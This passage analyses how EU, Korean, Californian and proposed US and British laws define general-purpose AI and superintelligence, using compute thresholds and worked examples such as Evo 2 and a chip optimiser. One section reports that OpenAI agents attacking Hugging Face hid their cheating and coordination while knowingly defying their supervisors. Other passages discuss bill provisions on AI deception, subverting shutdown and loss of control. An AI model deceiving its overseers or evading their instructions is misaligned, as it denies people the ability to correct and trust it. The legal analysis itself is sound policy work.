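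For a drafter, the most useful part of the Commission's guidelines is the examples of large but narrow models. One model is trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations, ten times the indicative figure. It shows both signs of a general-purpose model, high compute and text output, but it is not one because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines reach the same result for large models built only to play chess or video games, or to model the weather or other physical systems. If the EU had used compute alone, all of these models would have counted as general-purpose AI.

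A model that controls many kinds of robot could present the opposite problem. It would output movements, which are not on the list, so the Commission could cover it only through the exception, no matter how many jobs it could do. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties, limited to its own changes, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations. A hospital supplier that adapts the model would take on these duties only if its extra training took more than 10^24 operations, and fine-tuning on radiology reports would use a tiny fraction of that. If the supplier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of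 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model in the Act's higher tier.

The one-third rule is easy to apply and exempts many small firms. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect of the change. A short round of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training, so a modifier could make a model considerably more dangerous while staying far below the threshold.

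### Compute thresholds for the most capable models

The EU Act's higher tier is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as the technology improves. The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

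The developer has to notify the Commission, but can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the tier by a formal decision. The criteria for that decision include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is, which tools it has access to and how many people use it. The Act therefore considers autonomy only at this stage, as one factor among several.

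Developers in the higher tier have to test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice explains these duties in much more detail, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only the companies that sign it.

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, and a decree under it sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for duties to assess and manage risk. Korea combines this threshold with a power to designate models and a test of how people use a system. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since the same month, also uses 10^26, but only for foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Unlike the EU's definition, this one depends on how the developer designed the model as well as on what the model can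 do.

| Operations | Law or guideline | Effect above the threshold | Must the model also be general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines | Model probably counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video | Yes |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | Yes |
| 10^26 | California, SB 53 | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents | Yes |
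| 10^26 | South Korea | Duties to assess and manage risks | Not by its definitions |

Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the lowest figure in the table is a thousandth of the highest. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's higher tier but below the thresholds in California and Korea.

The legal effect of a compute threshold matters at least as much as its size. A developer just above Europe's threshold of 10^25 can present evidence about its model, while a developer just below California's threshold of 10^26 has no duties under Senate Bill 53, however capable its model is, until the legislature changes the number. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the bill's definitions every year from 2027. California also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and other major modifications, so a developer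 can't stay under the threshold by moving training to a later stage.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The EU's approach is unusual. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals in 20 jurisdictions where no company trains frontier models, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China because the leading developers are there. Five researchers worked from the original texts, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

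Seventeen of the 20 had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI. But binding law rarely contained one. Only five of the 20 binding instruments had a definition:

- the EU AI Act
- Korea's Framework Act
- the decree under Korea's Framework Act
- an Australian online safety standard
- a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts

The Australian standard applies to suppliers of internet services, and the Brazilian resolution applies to courts that adopt AI, so neither puts duties on the company that trains a model. Nearly half of the strategies, guidance documents and other non-binding texts had a definition, but the wording matters much less there.

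Some AI laws don't need to define general-purpose models. A law against AI-generated sexual images of children has to describe the images and the conduct, and a definition of general-purpose models would add little. A definition matters more for a duty to test a model before release, because the developer has to know in advance whether the duty applies. Schwab and colleagues found no such binding duty on model developers outside the EU.

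Just over two thirds of the study's 52 definitions do not mention generality, the capacity to perform a variety of tasks. Many list types of content instead, such as text, images and sound. Two of the five binding instruments are Korean, but none of Korea's four definitions mentions a variety of tasks. Those definitions refer to scale, training data, how advanced a system is and its potential impact. A very large bounded system could arguably meet all of these criteria.

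The two-thirds figure includes 18 definitions of generative AI that have none of the six features the researchers looked for, probably because their drafters were trying to describe what a system produces. Of the other 34 definitions, about half mention a variety of tasks. The researchers also based the six features partly on the EU Act, so it is not surprising that only the EU has all six. They acknowledge this. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

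The uncertainty about what a definition applies to is harder to dismiss. Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Others use "system" while listing properties of a model, or refer only to "AI" or "technology". A company that builds a product on someone else's model could not tell from such wording whether the duty fell on it or on the model's developer.

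International law is even less helpful. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding treaty on AI. It defines AI in general and has no separate category for general-purpose models.

### The call for a prohibition and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Existing laws regulate general-purpose AI without banning it, but several proposals would ban superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links bills in the United States and Britain to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

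The best-known call for a ban is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, the group Aguirre co-founded. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cites it in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks. They want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. A statute would also need to specify who judges the scientific consensus and who measures public support, which the statement leaves open.

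An American bill had already tried to define the term more precisely. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. Its text, which is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of these characteristics:

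1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The definition requires autonomy, breadth and potential self-modification together, so it resembles Aguirre's triple overlap with an extra condition. A system that outperformed every expert but only answered questions would not qualify unless someone could easily make it autonomous. Without that exception, a developer could avoid the definition by releasing the model without the agent software and leaving customers to add it.

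The definition is demanding in structure, but some of its wording is loose. S. 2938 requires only that a system "potentially exhibit" a capacity for self-modification that "could plausibly" circumvent control. A lawyer could argue that this covers many programs that write code. The bar is also low for something called superintelligence. A system has to match people in most domains, but the text doesn't specify whether those people are average adults or leading experts. Under most of the definitions in section 1, a system at that level would be AGI.

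This looseness would do limited harm because no company's duties depend on the definition. S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. Department officials would study whether systems could become superintelligent and prepare options for Congress, including nationalisation.

Companies' duties depend on a different term, "advanced artificial intelligence system", which means any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer of such a system would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and weights if officials asked for them. It could not release the system until it complied, and would pay at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Unlike California's law, S. 2938 does not require the system to be general, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be covered as well as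 a chatbot. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This leaves the decision to elected politicians, though they might be slow to make it.

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. AGORA's copy, from February 2026, still lists it as a proposal.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

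Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a real prohibition a year later. On 3 September 2026, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as forthcoming legislation, and the two men introduced it on 23 September. The published descriptions of what it bans changed between those dates:

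| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

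The earlier wording comes from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording from their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both are summaries, so the bill's wording may differ in detail. But *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), which links to the bill, also describes the bill's test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

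The change in wording could decide whether a system is legal. Suppose a system does better than people at 35 of 100 cognitive tasks, equally well at 25 and worse at 40. It matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, which is surely a broad range, so the summary of 3 September would make it illegal. It exceeds people at only 35, which is not most of them, so the later wording would make it legal unless it met the alternative test. Under S. 2938, its 60 tasks would meet the breadth requirement, but it would also need autonomy and the potential for self-modification to fall within the definition.

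The later version is better. A ban on every system that matches people across a broad range of tasks would cover much of what companies call AGI, and arguably some models already on sale, and the word "superintelligence" doesn't fit those systems well. Even the later version sets a lower threshold than the October 2025 statement, because a system could exceed people in most domains without outperforming everyone at nearly everything. The summaries also don't specify which people the system is compared with.

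Precision matters especially here because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give fair notice of what it forbids. Researchers need to know whether "human performance" refers to a typical adult or the best specialist, and which list of domains the court will use.

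The main structural difference from S. 2938 is that the Sanders and Casar bill makes a system illegal if it meets either test. The power test can therefore cover a dangerous system that a test of breadth would miss because its abilities have large gaps. But nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer it from performance on smaller tasks.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for these abilities now. Deception is too broad a criterion unless the bill narrows it, because a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. S. 2938 has a better definition, which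 limits "scheming behavior" to deceiving the AI's designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do.

The most immediate effect would come from a compute threshold. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Aguirre estimates that the leading models had already reached that threshold by early 2025, so the pause would affect all the leading developers however the bill defined "superintelligence". Europe uses the same threshold to decide which developers must assess risks, but lets them keep working while they do so.

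Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Few medical systems use close to 10^25 operations, so the bill probably wouldn't affect most of them. But a compute threshold applies regardless of what a system is for. If the sponsors want to protect large bounded systems for medicine, they could copy the Commission's approach and exempt models that demonstrably do only a narrow set of tasks.

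The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported in the autumn that the bill was still in committee.

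Before the November midterm elections, Sanders and Casar called the bill a top priority for Democrats if they won back Congress. This bill and S. 2938 lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress whoever wins.

### The British draft and its precursors

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft from May 2026, defines a superintelligent system by its power over the state rather than by comparing it with people. Under the draft, it is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer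 Daniel Greenberg for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

This definition usefully names the harm it is meant to address. A court would not have to choose a list of tasks or decide whether to compare the system with a typical adult or a Nobel Prize winner. But the definition has little to do with intelligence or generality. It might cover a narrow program that could disable the army's communications and exclude a system that surpassed every scientist but could not resist the authorities. The label "superintelligence" could therefore mislead people about what such a law covers.

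It also shares the main weakness of the American power test, since no laboratory can safely check whether a system would defeat the police. The draft therefore relies heavily on three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, of which computing capacity is the first. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers and how much capacity each one uses. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
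- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists cyberattacks, manipulation of people, acquisition of money and development of dangerous technology such as weapons.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names automated AI research and development.

A system has a precursor skill only if it can exercise the skill independently. The draft counts a system as independent when the person involved has only a nominal role, supplies money or access at the system's direction, or otherwise lacks meaningful control over the important steps. For example, a system would still be independent if a clerk approved every payment without reading it. This is one of the more careful legal descriptions of autonomy, because it depends on who directs the work rather than on whether a human is present.

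Anyone who deliberately does work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill would commit the main offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Recklessness would also be enough. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation, judging by the available evidence, would consider it a meaningful increase. Competent experts could easily disagree about that, so a conviction and a possible life sentence might depend on which expert the jury believed.

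Ministers would have to specify precautions for developers, such as filtering training data, and explain to Parliament how each precaution was meant to work. The precautions would also have to cover harmless abilities that are likely to improve a precursor skill. The draft never explicitly distinguishes between bounded and general systems, but this requirement would affect them differently. A general model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws, and one that gets better at conversation may get better at manipulation. A system that only reads heart scans doesn't pose this problem for its developer. In practice, the rules would apply mainly to general models, and developers of bounded systems could show fairly easily that they had complied.

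The ban on accelerants is stricter and clearer. It covers the aim of having AI carry out a substantial part of AI research while shaping its goals or methods without a person's approval at each important stage. A British laboratory that adopted OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher would very probably commit an offence, even if the resulting system could do nothing else. A drafter who accepts Good's argument that machines could design better machines might want this result, but one who wants to protect all bounded systems would need to make an exception for this one, because its bounded purpose is what makes it dangerous.

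The draft also has some ordinary mistakes. For example, section 20, which sets the penalty for ignoring the required precautions, refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Parliament could easily correct that. The larger obstacle is political, because bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain without the government's support.

| | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | British draft |
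|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | Autonomy, breadth and potential self-modification together | Better than people in most domains, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Able to overcome state authorities and seriously damage security |
| Consequence of the definition | Government studies and prepares options | Permanent ban | Permanent ban |
| Other triggers | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations; precursor characteristics | Precursor resources, skills and accelerants |
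| Maximum prison sentence | None | 20 years | Life |

Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A ban on superintelligence would target what a system can do, so enforcing it would depend on testing, and most of the testing bodies in the study have no power to act on their results. A country that passed such a ban would therefore need an inspectorate with access to unreleased models and the authority to stop work on them. Otherwise, it would learn of a violation only when the system was already dangerous.

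### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

The word "superintelligence" has also acquired a second official meaning in Washington. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In this sense, the term covers all AI, including narrow systems such as spam filters. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed unaware of the term's established meaning. He also promised to encourage superintelligence.

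A presidential instruction about vocabulary can't amend a statute, and the American bills contain their own definitions of "artificial superintelligence". Confusion is more likely in documents without a definitions section, such as joint declarations and voluntary agreements. If the United States and another government promised to cooperate on "super intelligence", one side might mean a future system beyond human control and the other every AI product now on sale. Negotiators who want to limit such future systems should specify in the agreement what abilities a system must have to be covered, rather than rely on the name.

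## Testing the legal definitions on six systems

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, the two American bills and the British draft often give different answers about the same product. Only the EU's definition is in force, and no court has ruled on how any of the four texts applies to these systems, so every result below is an interpretation that a judge could reject. The results for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also rely on summaries and press accounts of the bill. The six systems are:

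- AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules
- Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, which can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new genetic sequences
- a chip-layout optimiser, such as Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to place the components of a computer chip
- GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent
- a medical-notes product, which listens to a consultation, drafts notes for the doctor and runs on Astra or a similar model
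- a small open general model, in this case a hypothetical chatbot with 8 billion weights that anyone can download

| System | EU: general-purpose model? | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | No, it only predicts molecular structures | No, it is narrow and well below 10^26 operations | Probably not, as any help with weapons would be indirect | Probably not, because a scientist directs the work |
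| Evo 2 | Probably not, since it exceeds 10^23 operations but writes DNA, not language | No, at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations | Not on breadth or compute, but possibly for help with biological weapons | Unclear, because it might design something dangerous with little direction |
| Chip-layout optimiser | No, it only produces layouts | No, it is narrow and small | Probably not, because it does one job | Yes if it designs AI chips without approval at each stage, otherwise probably not |
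| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, and presumably in the higher tier | Duties very likely, assuming more than 10^26 operations; superintelligence arguable | Pause almost certain, assuming more than 10^25 operations; permanent ban arguable | Has at least one precursor skill; superintelligence arguable |
| Medical-notes product | The model is, but the product is probably not a general-purpose system | Only if the seller owns or substantially modifies a large enough model | Possibly, because of the model inside it | Probably not for the product; the model has the same problems as Astra |
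| Small open general model | Yes, at 7.2 × 10^23 operations with text output | No, it is too small | Probably not, because it is small and weaker than people in most domains | Not superintelligence, but training it might improve a precursor skill |

The first three systems are bounded in capability, and the other three are general models or contain one. A drafter who wants to restrict powerful general systems but not bounded ones would want a clear "no" in each of the first three rows. The EU's definition comes close to this. The answers under S. 2938 are right, but its duties would apply to a narrow model whose training exceeded 10^26 operations. The two bans are further from a clear "no" for Evo 2 and the chip optimiser.

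### Evo 2 and the limits of counting operations

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for this purpose, the model's weights. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction. It takes about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. Evo 2 has a reported 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, each of them one letter of DNA:

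6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

This is about 22 times the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23, but less than a quarter of 10^25. The estimate is rough, partly because Evo 2 does not use the standard language-model design, but the true figure would fall below 10^23 only if the estimate were more than 20 times too high.

The rule of thumb doesn't suit every system. AlphaFold 3 applies the same weights to many pairs of positions within a molecule, so multiplying weights by tokens would greatly underestimate its compute. A statute that relies on compute should therefore require developers to count the operations they used, and allow the rule of thumb only where it is accurate.

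If the small open model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Evo 2 used about three times as much, although the small model can attempt a far wider range of tasks. A compute threshold alone therefore cannot cover the small model without also covering Evo 2.

The EU avoids this problem by also looking at outputs. It would be a weak argument to say that Evo 2 produces text because DNA is written with four letters. The Commission's reasons for counting language don't apply to DNA, which Evo 2 can't use to explain a contract, for example.

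There is a stronger argument that Evo 2 is general within biology, because it works on bacteria, plants and animals and handles several kinds of problem without retraining. The EU's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" doesn't specify how different the tasks have to be. The Commission's weather example suggests that many predictions within one scientific field still count as a narrow set, so Evo 2 is probably outside the definition.

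Evo 2 may still be dangerous. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data because a model that can write genomes might help someone design a pathogen. Accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill differ on how it would treat this risk. Roll Call lists the capacity to help design biological weapons as a precursor characteristic, while Common Dreams reports that Casar described a prohibition on using AI to design them. A ban on use would not affect Evo 2 until someone misused it, whereas a ban on the capacity would require tests of how much it could help a weapons maker.

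The bill's power test, as Stan describes it, requires an ability to plan, so it would probably not cover Evo 2. The British draft is less clear. A system has the relevant precursor skill if it can independently "design, produce, modify or procure" biological weapons, so design alone is enough. A biologist who chooses the target, discards most of the model's suggestions and tests the rest is clearly directing the work. But if someone asked for a virus and made whatever the model produced, a prosecutor could argue that the model had designed it independently.

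### Whether the bans already cover Astra

The Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September would have banned systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of "domains or tasks". The word "or" largely determines whether this covered models already on sale. On the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored nine or more out of ten in only three domains, too few to call a broad range. But a prosecutor could count tasks instead, and those three domains contain hundreds, from summarising a lease to solving an equation.

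The later wording, which requires a system to exceed people in most domains or tasks, is harder to meet. GPT-5 would clearly not meet it if a court counted domains. Astra is much more capable, but without an official list of tasks, nobody can say whether it exceeds people at most of them. A developer could choose tasks that put Astra outside the definition, even if a prosecutor's list would put it inside.

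Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The claim is doubtful for the test of breadth but much more plausible for the precursor characteristics, which include the capacity to deceive humans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination. They also acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The attack happened before Astra's release, so it doesn't prove that the released model would do the same, but it shows that current systems can deceive people.

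The strength of Reason's objection depends on what the bill does about these traits. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill bans systems that display them. Stan, citing the bill's section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Sanders and Casar said in their earlier summary that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which suggests that a developer could make some systems lawful by removing those capabilities. Reason is largely right if the traits are grounds for a ban, but if they are only warning signs, Astra would face closer monitoring once the pause ended.

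Whether Astra meets the definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 is also arguable. It can do long tasks without help, which supports a finding of autonomy, but its breadth is uncertain for the reasons above. The bill's third condition, potential self-modification, covers only self-modification "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". A court could therefore exclude an ordinary coding agent that edits its own software.

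The British definition has a different weakness: the ability to "circumvent" the authorities can be enough to make a system superintelligent. Given Astra's hacking skills, a prosecutor could argue that it can circumvent the intelligence services and so seriously damage national security. ControlAI's draft counts a skill as a precursor only if the system can exercise it independently, but puts no such condition on superintelligence itself. A program that only helped human hackers might therefore count as superintelligent without having the precursor skill for cyberattacks.

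If a court accepted that argument, anyone in Britain who deliberately operated Astra would risk life imprisonment. Judges would probably resist such a broad reading of a criminal law, but the drafters shouldn't rely on that. They could apply the same condition of independence to superintelligence and replace "circumvent" with a stronger word.

### The chip optimiser as automated AI research

The British draft bans work towards automated AI research, and its examples include designing and optimising hardware "primarily intended" for AI. A chip-layout optimiser is one of the narrowest systems in the table. An engineer gives it a list of components, the connections between them and the area of the chip. It tries different arrangements and keeps those that shorten the wires without crowding them. Whether the ban covers this depends on three points:

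1. **The chip's purpose.** An optimiser working on a phone's radio chip is outside the ban, but the same software could be inside it when an engineer uses it on an AI chip. A graphics chip sold for both games and AI would be harder to classify.
2. **The system's influence.** The optimiser has to determine or materially influence the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the work. It probably does, because the layout is part of the design and affects the chip's speed and power use.
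3. **Human approval.** The ban applies only if no person has specified or approved those objectives, designs or methods before each material stage. In ordinary use, an engineer sets the goal and checks the layout before the chip moves to the next stage.

The third point probably keeps ordinary use outside the ban. But a prosecutor could reply that the layout is a material stage, and that nobody approved the design before the optimiser produced it. The draft doesn't specify whether approving the objectives is enough. Its autonomy test also cites its own subsection by mistake, instead of the one that defines automated research.

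Suppose a company connects the optimiser to software that chooses the chip's architecture, checks the design and orders production without anyone's approval. If the chips are for AI, the ban would very probably cover this, even though the system could only design chips. The company could not defend itself against the main charge by showing that it wanted to save energy, because the draft rules out a defence based on intended benefits. It also rules out the defence that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes.

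A drafter who fears that AI will speed up its own development may want this result, since better chips allow larger training runs. But a layout tool that saves an engineer a week is a much smaller step than a system that decides what to build. The draft could limit the hardware example to systems that choose the architecture or order production without approval. It could also state that an engineer's approval of a layout before manufacture is enough.

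### Products and small models

In the case of the medical-notes product, the same restriction can work well or badly depending on who has to comply. The EU Act divides the duties between Astra's developer and the notes company, and would treat the product as a general-purpose system only if it could serve a variety of purposes. The company has a strong case that the product can't if the software accepts only recordings of consultations and fills in a fixed form, but a weaker one if the only restriction is an instruction that a doctor can override by prompting the model.

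Under the text of S. 2938 in AGORA, the notes company would be a developer if it "owns, or substantially modifies" a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that only sends recordings and instructions to someone else's model probably modifies nothing. One that fine-tunes its own version might have to join the federal testing programme, and officials could ask it for weights and training data that it has never had. The bill doesn't define "substantially". The Commission's one-third rule is a crude measure of how much a change matters, but with a rule like it the company would know whether its changes were substantial.

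The Sanders–Casar bill raises a similar problem. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the notes company sells very restricted access to such a system. The 3 September summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the banned level, without specifying who. Astra's developer could remove the product's limits in minutes, while a hospital that bought the product might be unable to. A drafter should judge the model by what its developer could change, and the product by what a skilled user could change.

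S. 2938's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" could also help regulators monitor bounded products, because it includes cases where a system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. If the notes product started to recommend drug doses, it would meet this definition. "Loss of control" is an alarming name for such an error, but a duty to report it would let a regulator check whether a product was staying within its stated purpose.

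The Commission's 10^23 figure may separate small general models that have much the same range of abilities. The hypothetical open model is above the figure, but a model with 3 billion weights trained on 5 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^22 operations to train and fall just below it. The EU can tolerate this because the figure is only indicative and because EU law exempts most open models below the higher tier from some documentation duties.

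The British draft could be much harsher on small models. Its test of a material improvement refers to "the AI system's capacity", so it compares the system with its own earlier state, not with what is already available. A student who trained a weak model to break into badly protected websites on its own might make a material improvement, even if criminals could already download something far better. The draft requires ministers to keep the burden of its precautions proportionate to the risk, but that doesn't change the main offence. Parliament could solve most of this problem by defining improvements relative to the best systems already in public use.

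### When a law should require several properties together

Because S. 2938 requires three properties together, a developer can avoid its definition of superintelligence by withholding one of them. This is a serious loophole only if someone can easily put the missing property back:

- A customer can often restore autonomy by adding agent software. The bill's phrase "can easily be modified" covers this.
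- A developer can withhold self-modification by denying the system access to its own weights and training code. Customers might be unable to restore that access, but the developer could do it by changing a permission.
- Restoring breadth usually requires more training. But a developer gains nothing by leaving out a domain or two, because the bill refers to most domains.

A law does something useful if it leads developers to reliably withhold a property, and Aguirre's proposal for Tool AI depends on their doing so. When the danger comes from a combination of properties, as with a general agent that could escape human control, a ban should therefore cover only systems that have all of them. It should also specify how hard it must be to restore a missing property. For instance, a court could treat a property as absent only if a skilled team with full access to the model could not restore it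 within 30 days, using 1 per cent of the original training compute. Those numbers are illustrative, but such a rule is much easier to apply than the word "easily".

A joint test, which a system meets only if it has several properties at once, is a bad choice for a danger that needs only one ability. If Evo 2 could design a pandemic virus, it would be dangerous without autonomy or general knowledge, because a person could supply both. For such abilities, a law should use a separate threshold that one ability is enough to trigger.

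### Exempting systems by their demonstrated range

Any law with a compute threshold needs an exemption like the Commission's for large but narrow models. The developer should have to show by testing the trained model that its range is limited, and a label or contract should not be enough. Evo 2 could qualify. The medical-notes company could show that its product was bounded, but the exemption should not extend to the model inside it.

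The exemption should remove only the duties that exist because a system is general. It shouldn't remove a duty to test for biological weapons, since a genome model may be narrow and still dangerous. It should also lapse when the developer retrains a system in a way that could widen its range.

The British draft already has a limit of this kind for manipulation, one of its four precursor skills. Manipulation counts only if it is "not materially limited by the nature of the action" that the system persuades people to take. A program that could talk people into only one harmful act would therefore be outside the definition.

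The skill of acquiring money has no such limit and covers any system that can independently obtain enough financial assets to buy services or equipment. An automated trading program arguably does this already, if it adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify. A bank that deliberately made its trading program more profitable could therefore commit the main offence, even if the program could only trade shares. The drafters could exclude most such programs by requiring that a system be able to make money in many unrelated ways.

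### Who updates the threshold and who has to prove what

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, an eighth as many. S. 2938 requires the energy secretary to propose policies that account for improvements in efficiency, but it leaves any change in the threshold to Congress.

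The British draft gives ministers more freedom. They could add precursor skills by regulation, with Parliament's approval. They would also have to review their reasons for the required precautions at least every six months. Adding skills by regulation is faster, but it lets ministers widen the scope of a crime that carries a life sentence, and a busy Parliament might approve the change without much scrutiny.

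A sensible compromise is to let a regulator update the numbers and tests within limits the legislature sets. The regulator could quickly change the threshold for testing and reporting after publishing its evidence. Any change that criminalized a new class of systems should require a legislative vote and enough notice for developers to stop building them.

The burden of proof should also depend on what happens to a developer who fails to meet it. The EU's burden on developers above 10^25 operations is fair, because they have most of the evidence and would have to do more safety work if they lost the argument. The Sanders–Casar bill would similarly require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. That burden is defensible for a general model at the frontier, but Evo 2's developer should have to demonstrate the model's range only once, unless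 the model changes.

The British draft goes further and puts part of the burden of proof on defendants who could go to prison. It presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever someone's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. The prosecution must still show that the person ignored the risk or acted unreasonably, but failure to follow the required precautions can be enough to show this unless there is evidence to the contrary. An individual who relies on the draft's defence of lack of intention must also prove it.

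These presumptions would be reasonable in a licensing system, where the usual penalty is a delay or a fine. They are much harder to justify when the underlying skill is as loosely defined as acquiring money. In a criminal case, the prosecution should have to prove that the system met the definition and that the defendant knew, or consciously ignored, the facts that made it qualify.

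## Building a bounded system and keeping it bounded

An exemption for systems with a limited range is useful only if developers can build such systems and keep their range from widening later. Developers can impose limits at several stages, from the choice of training data to the instructions a finished model receives. Earlier limits generally leave less of the excluded capability in the system for someone else to recover.

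| Design choice | What it limits | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on data from one field | What the model can do | Someone trains the model further, or the field itself contains dangers |
| Filter chosen material out of broad training data | Particular knowledge | Someone adds the missing material by training or supplies it in use |
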